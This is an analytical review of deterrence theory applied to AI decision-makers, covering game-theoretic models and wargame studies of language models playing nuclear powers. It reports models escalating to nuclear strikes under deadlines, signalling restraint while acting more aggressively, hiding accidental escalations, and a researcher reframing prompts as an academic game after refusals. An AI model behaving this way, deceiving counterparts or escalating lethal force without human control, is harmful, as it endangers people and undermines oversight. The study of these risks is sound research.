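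Suppose two states dispute territory that yields 100 a year for two years. The declining state would win a war 60% of the time this year but only 10% of the time next year. War costs each side 10 and settles who owns the territory for both years. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10, or 110, to the declining state. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year a war would be worth nothing to it, so the rising state could demand everything. The declining state therefore attacks.

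Both states would be better off if the rising state let the declining state keep 60 a year. The declining state would get 120 instead of 110, and the rising state 80 instead of the 70 it can expect from war. But by next year the rising state would have no reason to honour the deal.

Programmers could write the division into a machine's instructions, but the rising state's government could rewrite those instructions the next year. For the promise to be credible, the government would have to give up control of its machine or hand some of that control to the other side.

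Sadat was in something like the declining state's position in 1973, when he expected the military balance to get worse for Egypt. Payne feared that AI could put more states in that position. If one power's lead in AI seemed about to become permanent dominance, its rivals might take great risks to stop it. He thought rivals with nuclear weapons would be less alarmed, unless the leading power's AI could prevent them from retaliating.

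*The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, lists further reasons for rational actors to fight. One is the cost of peace. If two states must each spend 3 a year on arms to deter each other, ten years of peace cost each of them 30, and a war that cost 20 and ended the rivalry would be cheaper. A machine that added up every year's budget would identify the cheaper option sooner than a government that planned only as far as the next election.

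### When the numbers favour a first strike

Nuclear weapons protect their owner only if some of them would survive an attack. Payne expected AI to improve the odds of a successful first strike on a small arsenal, and gave the example of swarms of underwater robots that could make submarines harder to hide.

Suppose a country has ten missiles. An attacker would gain 10 by destroying them all, but even one surviving missile would inflict the full loss of 90. The table compares an accurate machine with a frightened leader who treats the loss as ten times worse than it is, assuming that each missile survives or is destroyed independently of the others.

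| Chance of destroying each missile | Chance that at least one survives | Machine with w = 1 (threshold 0.10) | Frightened leader with w = 10 (threshold about 0.011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 18% | Holds back | Holds back |
| 99% | 9.6% | Attacks | Holds back |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | Attacks | Attacks |

An improvement of one percentage point is enough to change the machine's decision. Dread would deter the leader for longer, but a large enough improvement in technology would overcome it too. The threatened country could protect itself against both by building more missiles. If it had 200, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one would still face an 87% chance of retaliation.

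Acknowledging uncertainty could also restrain the machine. If it gave equal odds to a 98% and a 99% kill rate, it would put the chance of retaliation at about 14% and hold back. The danger is greatest when a machine is confident in a kill rate it cannot test because no one has ever fought such a war.

### Does the theory apply to machines at all?

Johnson would object to the whole exercise. He argued in 2020 that existing deterrence theory doesn't carry over to AI. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review in Arms Control Today of his book *AI and the Bomb* (2023), quotes his conclusion that "rationality-based deterrence logic appears an increasingly untenable proposition". The book opens with an imagined war between China and the United States that lasts less than two hours, kills millions of people, and leaves nobody on either side able to explain what happened.

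In that passage, Johnson cites complex information, misinformation and manipulation as reasons. All three would corrupt a human leader's estimates of p, B and C as well as a machine's. They are good reasons to doubt that a machine's estimates would be accurate in a real crisis, which considerably weakens the case that a calculating machine would be easier to deter. They don't show that a machine with sound estimates would ignore a threat.

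His objection about signals is more specific to machines. He cites a wargame by the research organisation RAND as evidence that AI would be less reliable than people at understanding deterrent signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. As Payne recalled in his interview, the organisers told human players to imagine that both sides had autonomous systems. The players escalated quickly because they assumed that the enemy's system was more ready to escalate than their own. The game is therefore better evidence of how people expect machines to behave than of how machines interpret signals.

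Payne had similar doubts in 2021, saying that machines struggled with questions such as how hard an opponent would fight. With newer language models, those doubts seem outdated. *Shall We Play a Game*, from King's College London, reports that all three models Payne tested in 2026 understood that strategy is psychology. A model can understand that and still misjudge a particular opponent, as people often do.

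### The Universal Schelling Machine

In 2019 Payne proposed a thought experiment in which two machines face each other. He imagined an AI system, which he called a "Universal Schelling Machine", that could escalate a confrontation without asking anyone. He developed the idea in his book *I, Warbot* (2021).

The machine combines two of Schelling's ideas about threats. The first is what he called a threat that leaves something to chance. Two people are roped together on a clifftop, and one frightens the other by dancing near the edge. Neither wants to fall, but the dancer might slip. The second idea leaves nothing to chance. Two drivers race towards each other in a game of chicken, and one throws his steering wheel out of the window. He can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to, provided that he saw the wheel go and can still steer.

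Neither the owner of Payne's machine nor the owner's opponent can see how it reaches its decisions, which ought to make both of them careful. But an owner who switches it on without keeping any way to intervene can no longer back down. If both sides do this, only the machines can back down, and Payne saw no clear point at which either would. He meant the example to show that a state can make its threats more frightening by giving up control, and that it loses this advantage when its opponent does the same.

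In Payne's book, the decision-maker became a mix of humans and machines. Emma Salisbury writes in *Warbots*, her War on the Rocks review, that Payne ended up with more questions than answers. The humans might trust the AI too much or too little, and its involvement might change how an enemy judges risks. Hoffman (2023), in *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot*, thought this chapter on human-machine teams was the best in the book but described its findings as inconclusive.

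The steering-wheel comparison fits the owners better than the machines. A car without a steering wheel can't swerve, but Payne's machine still estimates the odds and predicts what its rival will do. It could swerve if it predicted a crash and its designers had made it count a crash as a loss.

Game theory gives a rough idea of how often two such machines would collide. Suppose each gains 10 if it stands firm and the other yields, loses 90 if both stand firm, and gets nothing if it yields. In one equilibrium, meaning a pattern that neither machine can improve on by changing its own behaviour, each stands firm with a probability equal to its deterrence threshold. If both count the loss in full, each stands firm 10% of the time and they collide in 1% of confrontations. If both count only a tenth of the loss, each stands firm about 53% of the time and they collide in 28%. (There are also equilibria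 in which one machine always yields, but the two would need some way to settle which.)

Even a 1% chance of collision may be too high if machines confront each other often. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in strategic scenarios. From this evidence, which he calls anecdotal, he suggests that AI strategists might trade dozens of moves a day, and that even models aware of the risk of escalation could spiral towards conflict. If 50 of those moves were separate confrontations, each with a 1% chance of collision, the chance of at least one collision would be about 39%.

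## How have AI models responded to threats in simulated crises?

Since 2024, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary states to see how the models behave in a crisis. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, describes one of the first experiments, in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let five off-the-shelf models play a wargame without human oversight. Several models tended to escalate. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to the wording of the scenario.

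In much of this early work, models made single decisions, which gave threats little chance to work. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, let models threaten one another over many turns and has become the most widely reported experiment of its kind. It is the closest so far to a test of deterrence between AI models, though its rules make the results hard to interpret.

### How Payne's tournament worked

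Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads. State Beta had 347 warheads but 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16.

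On each turn, a model assessed the crisis and its opponent's honesty, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal, which could include a threat, and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at once and saw each other's signal and action only after the turn ended. A threat therefore could not affect the opponent's choice until the next turn.

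The models chose their actions from a list of 30. Payne scored each one by how escalatory it was, but the models saw only written descriptions.

| Type of action | Number of options | Hidden score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Withdraw 50 km behind the border |
| Return to start line | 1 | 0 | Move all forces back to where they were before the crisis |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Sanctions, artillery exchanges, all-out conventional war |
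| Nuclear signals and threats | 4 | 125 to 350 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| Limited nuclear strikes | 3 | 450 to 725 | Strike a military target with a tactical weapon |
| Threats of strategic attack | 2 | 850 and 950 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| All-out nuclear attack | 1 | 1000 | Strike the capital and population centres |

The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and the gain grew with the gap between the two actions. A side that got five points ahead won outright. Otherwise, the side that was ahead at the deadline or at turn 40 won.

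Under these rules, a player who responded to a nuclear threat by de-escalating could lose ground on that turn. This loss from holding back is L in the deterrence model, and it raises the threshold to (B + L) / (B + wC). Nuclear strikes also destroyed part of each side's forces, but the rules list no separate penalty for losing a city. Payne had reminded the models how devastating nuclear war would be, but a model that played only to win had little reason to take deaths into account.

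### How often did opponents back down?

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. He gives several figures, which cover different things.

| What one side did | Number of cases | How often the opponent de-escalated on the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Took any nuclear-level action, from a signal upwards | 268 | 25% |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went higher (main text) | Not given | 18% |
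| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went higher (appendix) | 28 | 14% (4 cases) |
| Made a conditional threat of the form "if you do X, I will do Y" | 285 | 27% (77 cases) |

The two figures for tactical use may differ by a single case, since 5 out of 28 would be 18%. Payne's article for King's College London gives a third figure for tactical use, 25%, but that is the study's figure for all nuclear-level actions. None of these figures is precise, because there were only 28 cases. Even if the cases were independent, four successes out of 28 would be compatible with a true rate from about 5% to about 30%.

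GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats, so the 27% mostly reflects how opponents treated a player that threatened constantly and seldom followed through. Claude kept its word more often, but opponents still de-escalated after only 29% of its 34 threats. Payne found that Claude's record led opponents to take its warnings more seriously when they described it, but not to back down more often on the next turn.

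The models sometimes fought less fiercely, but none chose any of the eight concessions. The most accommodating action any of them took was to return to the start line, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of their choices. Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for them to surrender, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules and briefings discouraged concessions. Giving ground moved a player towards defeat, and in one scenario Payne told the models that three allies would reconsider their security commitments if they backed down.

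### Is de-escalation the right test?

A threat can succeed without making anyone de-escalate. Suppose two states are fighting a conventional war and one warns the other not to use nuclear weapons. If the other keeps fighting with tanks and aircraft, the warning may have worked, but Payne counts it as a failure because the fighting stayed at the same level. He measured something closer to compellence than to deterrence. Claude once warned Gemini that any nuclear launch against its territory would bring an overwhelming response. That threat should be judged by whether Gemini launched, not by whether it de-escalated.

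The figures also lack a baseline for how often opponents de-escalated after turns on which nobody had made a threat, so the 25% rate doesn't show whether threats had any effect. It would suggest that threats helped if the baseline were 15%, but that they made things worse if it were 35%.

At the top of the escalation ladder, the record looks much more like successful deterrence. At least one side threatened a strategic attack in 76% of the games, yet only one of about 650 choices was a deliberate all-out strike. Claude threatened strategic attack in most of its games but never carried one out. Fear of retaliation could explain this restraint, but so could safety training, or the fact that a player could win without destroying any cities. Payne thinks the models did have a line they were reluctant to cross, but that it was annihilation rather than the first use of a nuclear weapon, where human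 leaders have drawn it since 1945.

### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline except the 40-turn limit. In the other 12, the models knew there was a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, though half of these games ended in a knockout well before it. The results below exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
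|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly did what it said it would, and its opponents trusted it to hold back. Its threats then failed for a standard reason in deterrence theory: the opponent put the chance of punishment, p, too low for the threat to matter. Claude took advantage of its opponents' trust. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time when little was at stake, but once it escalated to higher levels, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced.

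GPT-5.2 also underestimated how far its rivals would go. Their actions averaged 43 points above its forecasts on Payne's scale. Claude's forecasts had almost no overall bias, and Gemini tended to overestimate how far its rivals would go. When Claude went further than it had signalled, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control and missed the possibility that it was deliberate. GPT-5.2 often recognised that it was losing but kept choosing restraint.

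Under a deadline, the model escalated much further. Its typical peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 in open-ended games, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900 in deadline games, which falls between the scale's two threats of strategic attack. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its deadline games, compared with one of its six open-ended games. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and noted that it would have no later turn to recover. It called nuclear use extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a limited nuclear strike and won the game.

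In the deterrence model, a deadline can make a threat fail without changing how much a decision-maker fears punishment. With the usual prize of 10 and loss of 90 at full cost weight, suppose holding back costs 5 while there is still time to recover and 70 on the final turn. The threshold then rises from 0.15 to 0.80, so a threat that would easily have stopped the player in the middle of the game can fail at the end.

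Payne suspects the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour. On this view, training gave GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint, but the prospect of certain defeat could outweigh it. He points out that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour was more dangerous because its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic attack and won by a knockout. In another game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as a bluff just before a nuclear attack. Both opponents had estimated p from a long record of GPT-5.2's behaviour on turns when it still had time to recover.

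### Was it really the deadline?

The deadline games also had more frightening stories. In one, intelligence agencies reported that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". In another, the enemy planned to overthrow the government, and the model's briefing said that "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. But he reports that in early rounds of the first-strike scenario, when he did not enforce the deadline, GPT-5.2 still chose to de-escalate.

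A simpler experiment supports him. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of agents choose between "attack" and "do nothing" for up to ten periods, with any attack ending the game. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. An agent did best if it attacked while the other did nothing, next best if both did nothing, worse if both attacked, and worst if it did nothing while the other attacked. Each version had 80 games.

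| Version of the game | Share of games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of periods | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know there are exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can send each other messages, unknown number of periods | 42.5% |

Every version had the same ten-period limit, so only the agents' knowledge of that limit can explain the difference between 65% and 100%. Game theorists would expect this, because in the tenth period there is no future peace to protect, so attacking is better whatever the other side does. Both agents can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the ninth period either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. In practice, the agents kept the peace for an average of 1.7 periods before going to war.

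Chupilkin's game shows that a deadline can make several models more aggressive, even without a frightening story. A state facing an AI decision-maker would therefore have reason to avoid ultimatums with deadlines, or at least to make sure the AI has a tolerable option when time runs out. The game doesn't test threats of retaliation, because the victim of an attack never gets another turn.

### When two players believe each other

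Deterrence theory usually assumes that believable threats on both sides keep the peace. In Payne's tournament, two copies of Claude rated each other's threats highly credible, but they reached nuclear signalling by turn 4, and their game was one of the shortest. On turn 5, one of them chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. By then, one side was 3.95 points behind and close to losing. On turn 7, that side threatened to destroy cities and won the game, while the other made a lesser nuclear threat. Payne concludes that high credibility sped up the conflict.

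But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The outcomes seem to have differed because each Claude expected a determined opponent, while each GPT-5.2 expected a cautious one. The two games also used different scenarios, and each pair played only once, so the results don't establish a general rule about credibility.

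The Claude game used a scenario in which a rising power challenges a declining one. In its reasoning, Claude cited an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again" and concluded that it had to press its advantage. A briefing that makes waiting look harmful gives each side a reason to fight even if it believes the other's threats, much as Sadat attacked in 1973 although he was sure that Israel would hit back. Payne counts the models' references to closing windows of opportunity as support for the theory that shifts in power cause wars, but this is weak evidence because he had put the idea in the briefing.

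Reassurance might have calmed two such players, and Chupilkin's results suggest that it doesn't require binding commitments. War was less common when agents could exchange non-binding messages. Merely expecting to be able to talk seems to have made them less likely to attack. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, and almost every war began in the first, whether or not the game allowed messages. So most of the drop in wars came from choices the agents made before they had read anything. Chupilkin instead attributes the drop to signalling and trust, and the agents did use their messages to propose rules and promise restraint.

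### Accidents and all-out strikes

Payne also built accidents into his game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the model whose action was replaced was told about the accident. There were 46 accidents, affecting about 7% of all actions and 18 of the 21 games.

The models handled these accidents badly. Payne had prompted them to consider telling their opponents that an escalation was unintended, but none ever did. Some hoped that the accident would make them look dangerously unpredictable. Their opponents took accidents for deliberate aggression. Kennedy could have made the same kind of mistake when Soviet forces shot down the U-2 over Cuba. Even a machine that calculates well would misjudge its opponent's intentions if it never considered that the opponent's weapons might have malfunctioned.

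Accidents also caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear strikes, both by GPT-5.2. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and limited strikes that it described as restricted to military targets in the other, but the accident rule turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose an all-out strike on purpose, on turn 4 of the scenario in which the briefing included a warning of an imminent enemy attack.

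*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Payne because accidents in his simulation could only make an action more aggressive, and he included them in the figures for what the models did. In the two GPT-5.2 cases the game then ended, so the model had no chance to explain or apologise. Payne states that accidents caused both strikes, but elsewhere he cites GPT-5.2's willingness to reach the top of the ladder as evidence that Claude's refusal to do so was learned. The criticism seems right on that point.

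The post also objects to the headline figure that 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear weapons, because even the most aggressive model chose a tactical nuclear strike or a higher level of escalation in at most 11% of its actions. Both figures can be true because a long game gives each side many chances to use nuclear weapons. If each side had a 5% chance of using them on each turn, there would be a roughly 80% chance that at least one side would do so in an average game of about 16 turns. The share of games with nuclear use is therefore a poor way to compare the models with each other or with people, unless the games are equally long.

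### The missing human players

No humans played Payne's scenarios, although Clark (2026), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 446*, reported that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans "in the same scenarios". Payne compares the models with history, which includes no war in which two nuclear powers fought under rules that rewarded the more aggressive side. He acknowledges that the human taboo against using nuclear weapons might also have broken under pressure that no leader has yet faced.

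War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes wargame data as fundamentally human, because expert players bring professional knowledge, unspoken beliefs and attitudes to risk shaped by their careers. A tournament between AI models provides evidence about those models, but it can't show whether generals would have used fewer nuclear weapons under the same rules.

The briefings also gave each leader a personality. Alpha's president was a young intellectual who worried about looking weak after early setbacks. Beta's premier was an unpredictable gambler with a taste for dramatic gestures. When Gemini wrote, as Beta's leader, that it projected "an image of unpredictable bravado", it was partly repeating its instructions. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. That is a good reason to think the briefings didn't create the differences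 between Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini. But the briefings may have made all three more aggressive, which is what matters for a comparison with humans.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into how real wars escalate. Keay gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from wargames, then runs it hundreds of times on specific conflicts, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. In these simulations, leaders tend to use nuclear weapons first when they are about to lose the conventional war, and nuclear use usually stays limited. Stalemates and pauses are more common than victories. Keay's exercises with human players pointed to the same trigger, but the model may partly be repeating the wargame findings it was given.

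In a Sky News report, republished by Q Radio as *AI willing to go nuclear in wargames study finds*, Payne warned against alarm, stressing that the study was purely experimental and that the models knew they were playing a game. He drew the lesson that safety limits are hard to make reliable when developers can't foresee every situation a model will face. GPT-5.2's behaviour fits that lesson, because anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have judged it very cautious.

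### Models beside human players

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) took four simulations that American universities had run with groups of students and gave six models the same reading material and choices. Three concerned international tensions in the Arctic, in the Middle East and around Taiwan, and the fourth concerned a wildfire in the United States. In each round, a player representing a country or organisation picked one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six.

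In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, which only the three international simulations had, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Picking at random from lists of that length would match the students about 17% to 33% of the time, so the models were by then doing little better than chance. This doesn't mean the models chose worse, and the students weren't experienced leaders, but it is a reason to be wary of using a model to stand in for a human adversary beyond the opening moves.

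All six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students also escalated, and were near the middle of the models' range. On this evidence, models as a group are not obviously more warlike than people, though individual models differ widely. But these games measured the severity of the players' choices and did not test whether anyone gave way to a threat.

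The models' explanations sounded peaceful and were mostly about stability, coordination and reducing risk. They contained little of the talk of deception and dominance that is common in Payne's transcripts. The two studies used some of the same or closely related models, so the setting seems to determine much of how a model talks about a crisis. An adversary who judged the models by their words would have underestimated them, because their actions grew more severe while their language stayed cooperative.

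Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, tested how a crisis's setting affects models by changing the description of a dispute over Greenland. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. When the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, all eight models became more aggressive, and the chance of a peaceful settlement halved. When the prompt instead stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, escalation returned to near its normal level. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 1.9% of the games.

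These results suggest that having coercion as an option made concessions harder to get, which would weaken the case for compellence. They don't prove this effect, because the change in the prompt affected every player. The American side may have become pushier, the Danish side more stubborn, or both. A clean test would keep the prompts the same and have one player issue a threat in only some games.

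### What newer models do when nobody can retaliate

None of these studies repeats Payne's tournament with newer models, though he has said that some follow-up work is under way. The closest substitute, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), tests a single decision. It gave nine models a scripted history of nine rounds of rising tension between two fictional countries and asked them to choose the tenth and last move. Only the model's own country had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. Each model made the choice 30 times in each condition.

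| Model | Launched when losing | Launched when level | Launched when already winning | Already winning, prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
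| Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83–100% | 100% | 87–100% |

Because p is zero, fear of punishment can't explain any restraint here. A model that held back must have given some weight to the act being wrong or wasteful, like the penalty M that a taboo imposes on human leaders. For Claude Opus, that penalty outweighed a guaranteed victory when the sides were level, but rarely when the alternative was defeat. For GPT-5.2, it didn't outweigh victory in either case.

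This result suggests another explanation for GPT-5.2's caution in Payne's open-ended games. If a moral objection to nuclear weapons had caused that caution, GPT-5.2 should have hesitated at least sometimes against an enemy that had none. It may instead have been responding to the risk of nuclear retaliation, in which case its opponents were deterring it. But the decision in Touchent's study came in the final round, which could also explain the result, because GPT-5.2 had dropped its caution near deadlines in Payne's games too. Touchent also told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and didn't mention civilians or ethics in the prompt.

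A model's moral restraint can vary with the language and instructions it is given. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the same situation in English and Japanese, and it wrote more often about the human and moral consequences of a strike in Japanese. When the prompt was in English and the model was already winning, its launch rate was 37% if it was told to reason in Japanese, compared with 93% if it was told to reason in English. The instruction itself also mattered, since the rate for the English prompt without it was only 40%. Several models refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

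A small change to Touchent's test would measure deterrence much more directly than Payne's tournament did. The prompt could state a chance of retaliation, starting at zero and rising in steps, while everything else stayed the same. The lowest chance at which a model stopped launching would be its deterrence threshold, p*, for that crisis. Human players could take the same test.

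## How predictable are AI decision-makers, and can an opponent exploit it?

A rival who learned an AI system's deterrence threshold could work out the smallest threat needed to stop it from attacking, or to make it give something up. Both calculations depend on the system responding to the next crisis as it did to the last one. A system that follows a fixed rule would do so, but language models often give different answers to the same question.

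### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers for their nuclear benchmark. They gave the models many versions of each scenario, changing which state the model advised and sometimes adding sentences that raised the pressure. The results below cover the crisis scenarios, where a model could choose to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

| Model | Answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use | Prompts on which all five runs agreed | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
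|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 16% | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 25% | 42% |
| All models | | 43% | 24% |

Almost all of the nuclear answers were threats, and every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often, so a consistent model isn't necessarily a cautious one. Inconsistency explains much of DeepSeek's high rate of nuclear answers, since about 78% of them came from prompts on which it chose a non-nuclear option in another run.

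The models were much more consistent on some other questions. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a state should build nuclear weapons, all five runs gave the same answer on 99% of prompts, nearly always against building them. Perhaps the answers vary mainly when there are good reasons on both sides. The models showed only a slight preference for particular positions in the list of answer options, so shuffling the options probably caused little of the disagreement between runs.

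How often the models gave nuclear answers depended heavily on which state they were advising. Averaged across the models, the share was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and just under 10% for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, raising DeepSeek's share by 8 percentage points and those of GPT and GLM by about 4, with no significant effect on the other five. Some of the differences between states may reflect real doctrine. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A rival who had studied a model working for one government could therefore misjudge the same model working for another.

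Engineers can make a model's answers more consistent by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. An earlier experiment suggests that this doesn't remove all the inconsistency. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models, all now old, to advise an American president in a crisis over Taiwan. The models wrote their own advice instead of picking from a list. The researchers collected 20 answers at a time and used software to score how much each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Swapping words for synonyms typically scores 0.08, and the researchers treated anything above 0.25 as a sign of a real difference.

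All five models gave substantively different answers from one run to the next. In one run, GPT-4 recommended withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops. In another, it recommended spending $200 million on automated defences and letting sailors use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, reduced the differences but did not remove them. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning led to different advice. Outsiders will not know exactly how officials will word a briefing in a real crisis, so they would struggle to predict even a model with no randomness.

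### Predictable on average

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. The researchers gave several models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. If this holds for crises, a model would be hardest to predict in a long and complicated confrontation. However, none of the tasks was a crisis, and a crisis has no set of correct answers to measure errors against.

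*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also distinguishes between reaching the same outcome each time and taking the same path to it. An opponent who tries to guess an AI's plans from its first few moves relies on the path being consistent.

An erratic machine can still deter a rival quite well. Suppose it backs down in 80% of runs of a certain crisis and fights in the other 20%. With the usual prize of 10 and loss of 90, a rival who gives the loss its full weight would not risk that crisis, because the 0.20 chance of a fight is above its threshold of 0.10. But a rival who can repeat a low-stakes provocation a hundred times doesn't need to predict each decision. It needs to know only the average, and will gain overall if the average favours it. Erratic behaviour also weakens reassurance, because a rival who fears being attacked anyway has less reason to hold back.

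An AI's owner could run it five times and follow the majority decision. If each run independently backs down 80% of the time, the majority will back down about 94% of the time. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers makes models more consistent. This makes the AI more reliable for its owner, but also easier for a rival to predict.

### Taking slices

Suppose a state publishes a fixed rule that its AI will punish any seizure of territory worth 10 or more. A rival can take territory worth 9, wait, and take 9 again. After ten rounds, it has gained 90 without triggering the rule.

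Strategists call this salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of getting his rivals to abandon one part of their own party after another, "cutting them off like slices of salami". Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War, describing intrusions that begin "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and gradually grow. Human leaders are vulnerable to it too, but a rival can't be sure where a human leader's line is, as it could with an AI that follows a published rule.

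The state could instead have its machine draw a new line at random between 0 and 10 each time. A slice of size s then brings punishment with probability s/10. If punishment costs the rival 90, the slice is worth

(1 − s/10)s − (s/10) × 90

which is negative for every slice, however thin. A slice of 1 has a 10% chance of punishment and is worth 0.9 − 9, or −8.1. A slice of 9 is worth −80.1. The punishment could be much lighter and still work, since any cost of 10 or more makes every slice a losing bet.

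Keeping a fixed line secret would not work as well. Suppose the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 but never moves, and the rival has 50 chances to take a slice of 1. The first slice carries a 10% risk of losing 90. If it doesn't cross the line, the rival knows that slices of 1 are safe and can take all 50. The rival's expected gain is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 90 = 36, so it has reason to probe.

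A drawback of a random line is that it sometimes triggers punishment for trivial or accidental intrusions. If patrol boats stray across the border 20 times a year and each intrusion counts as 0.5, each has a 5% chance of being punished. The chance of at least one punishment in a year is about 64%, compared with zero under the fixed line.

Some clear rules are harder to exploit by taking a little at a time. The machine could add up everything the rival has taken and punish once the total reaches 10, so the rival could take 9 only once. Or it could answer every seizure with a penalty slightly larger than the gain. But small penalties work only if the state is willing to respond to every minor seizure and the rival believes that it will. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that many territories "are just not worth a war".

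### Can a language model be unpredictable on purpose?

Drawing the line at random is what game theorists call a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses between actions with set probabilities. *Failure to Mix* (2025) uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why players need mixed strategies. A player who always chooses rock will lose every round to an opponent who knows it. If the player instead chooses rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, an opponent who always plays paper will still win half the rounds and lose only a quarter. With one point added for a win and one subtracted for a loss, that opponent gains an average of 0.25 points a round. If the player chooses each option a third of the time, no opponent can gain points on average.

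A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent who knows the strategy can gain against it than against perfect play. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 point a round, the lopsided mix 0.25, and the even mix zero.

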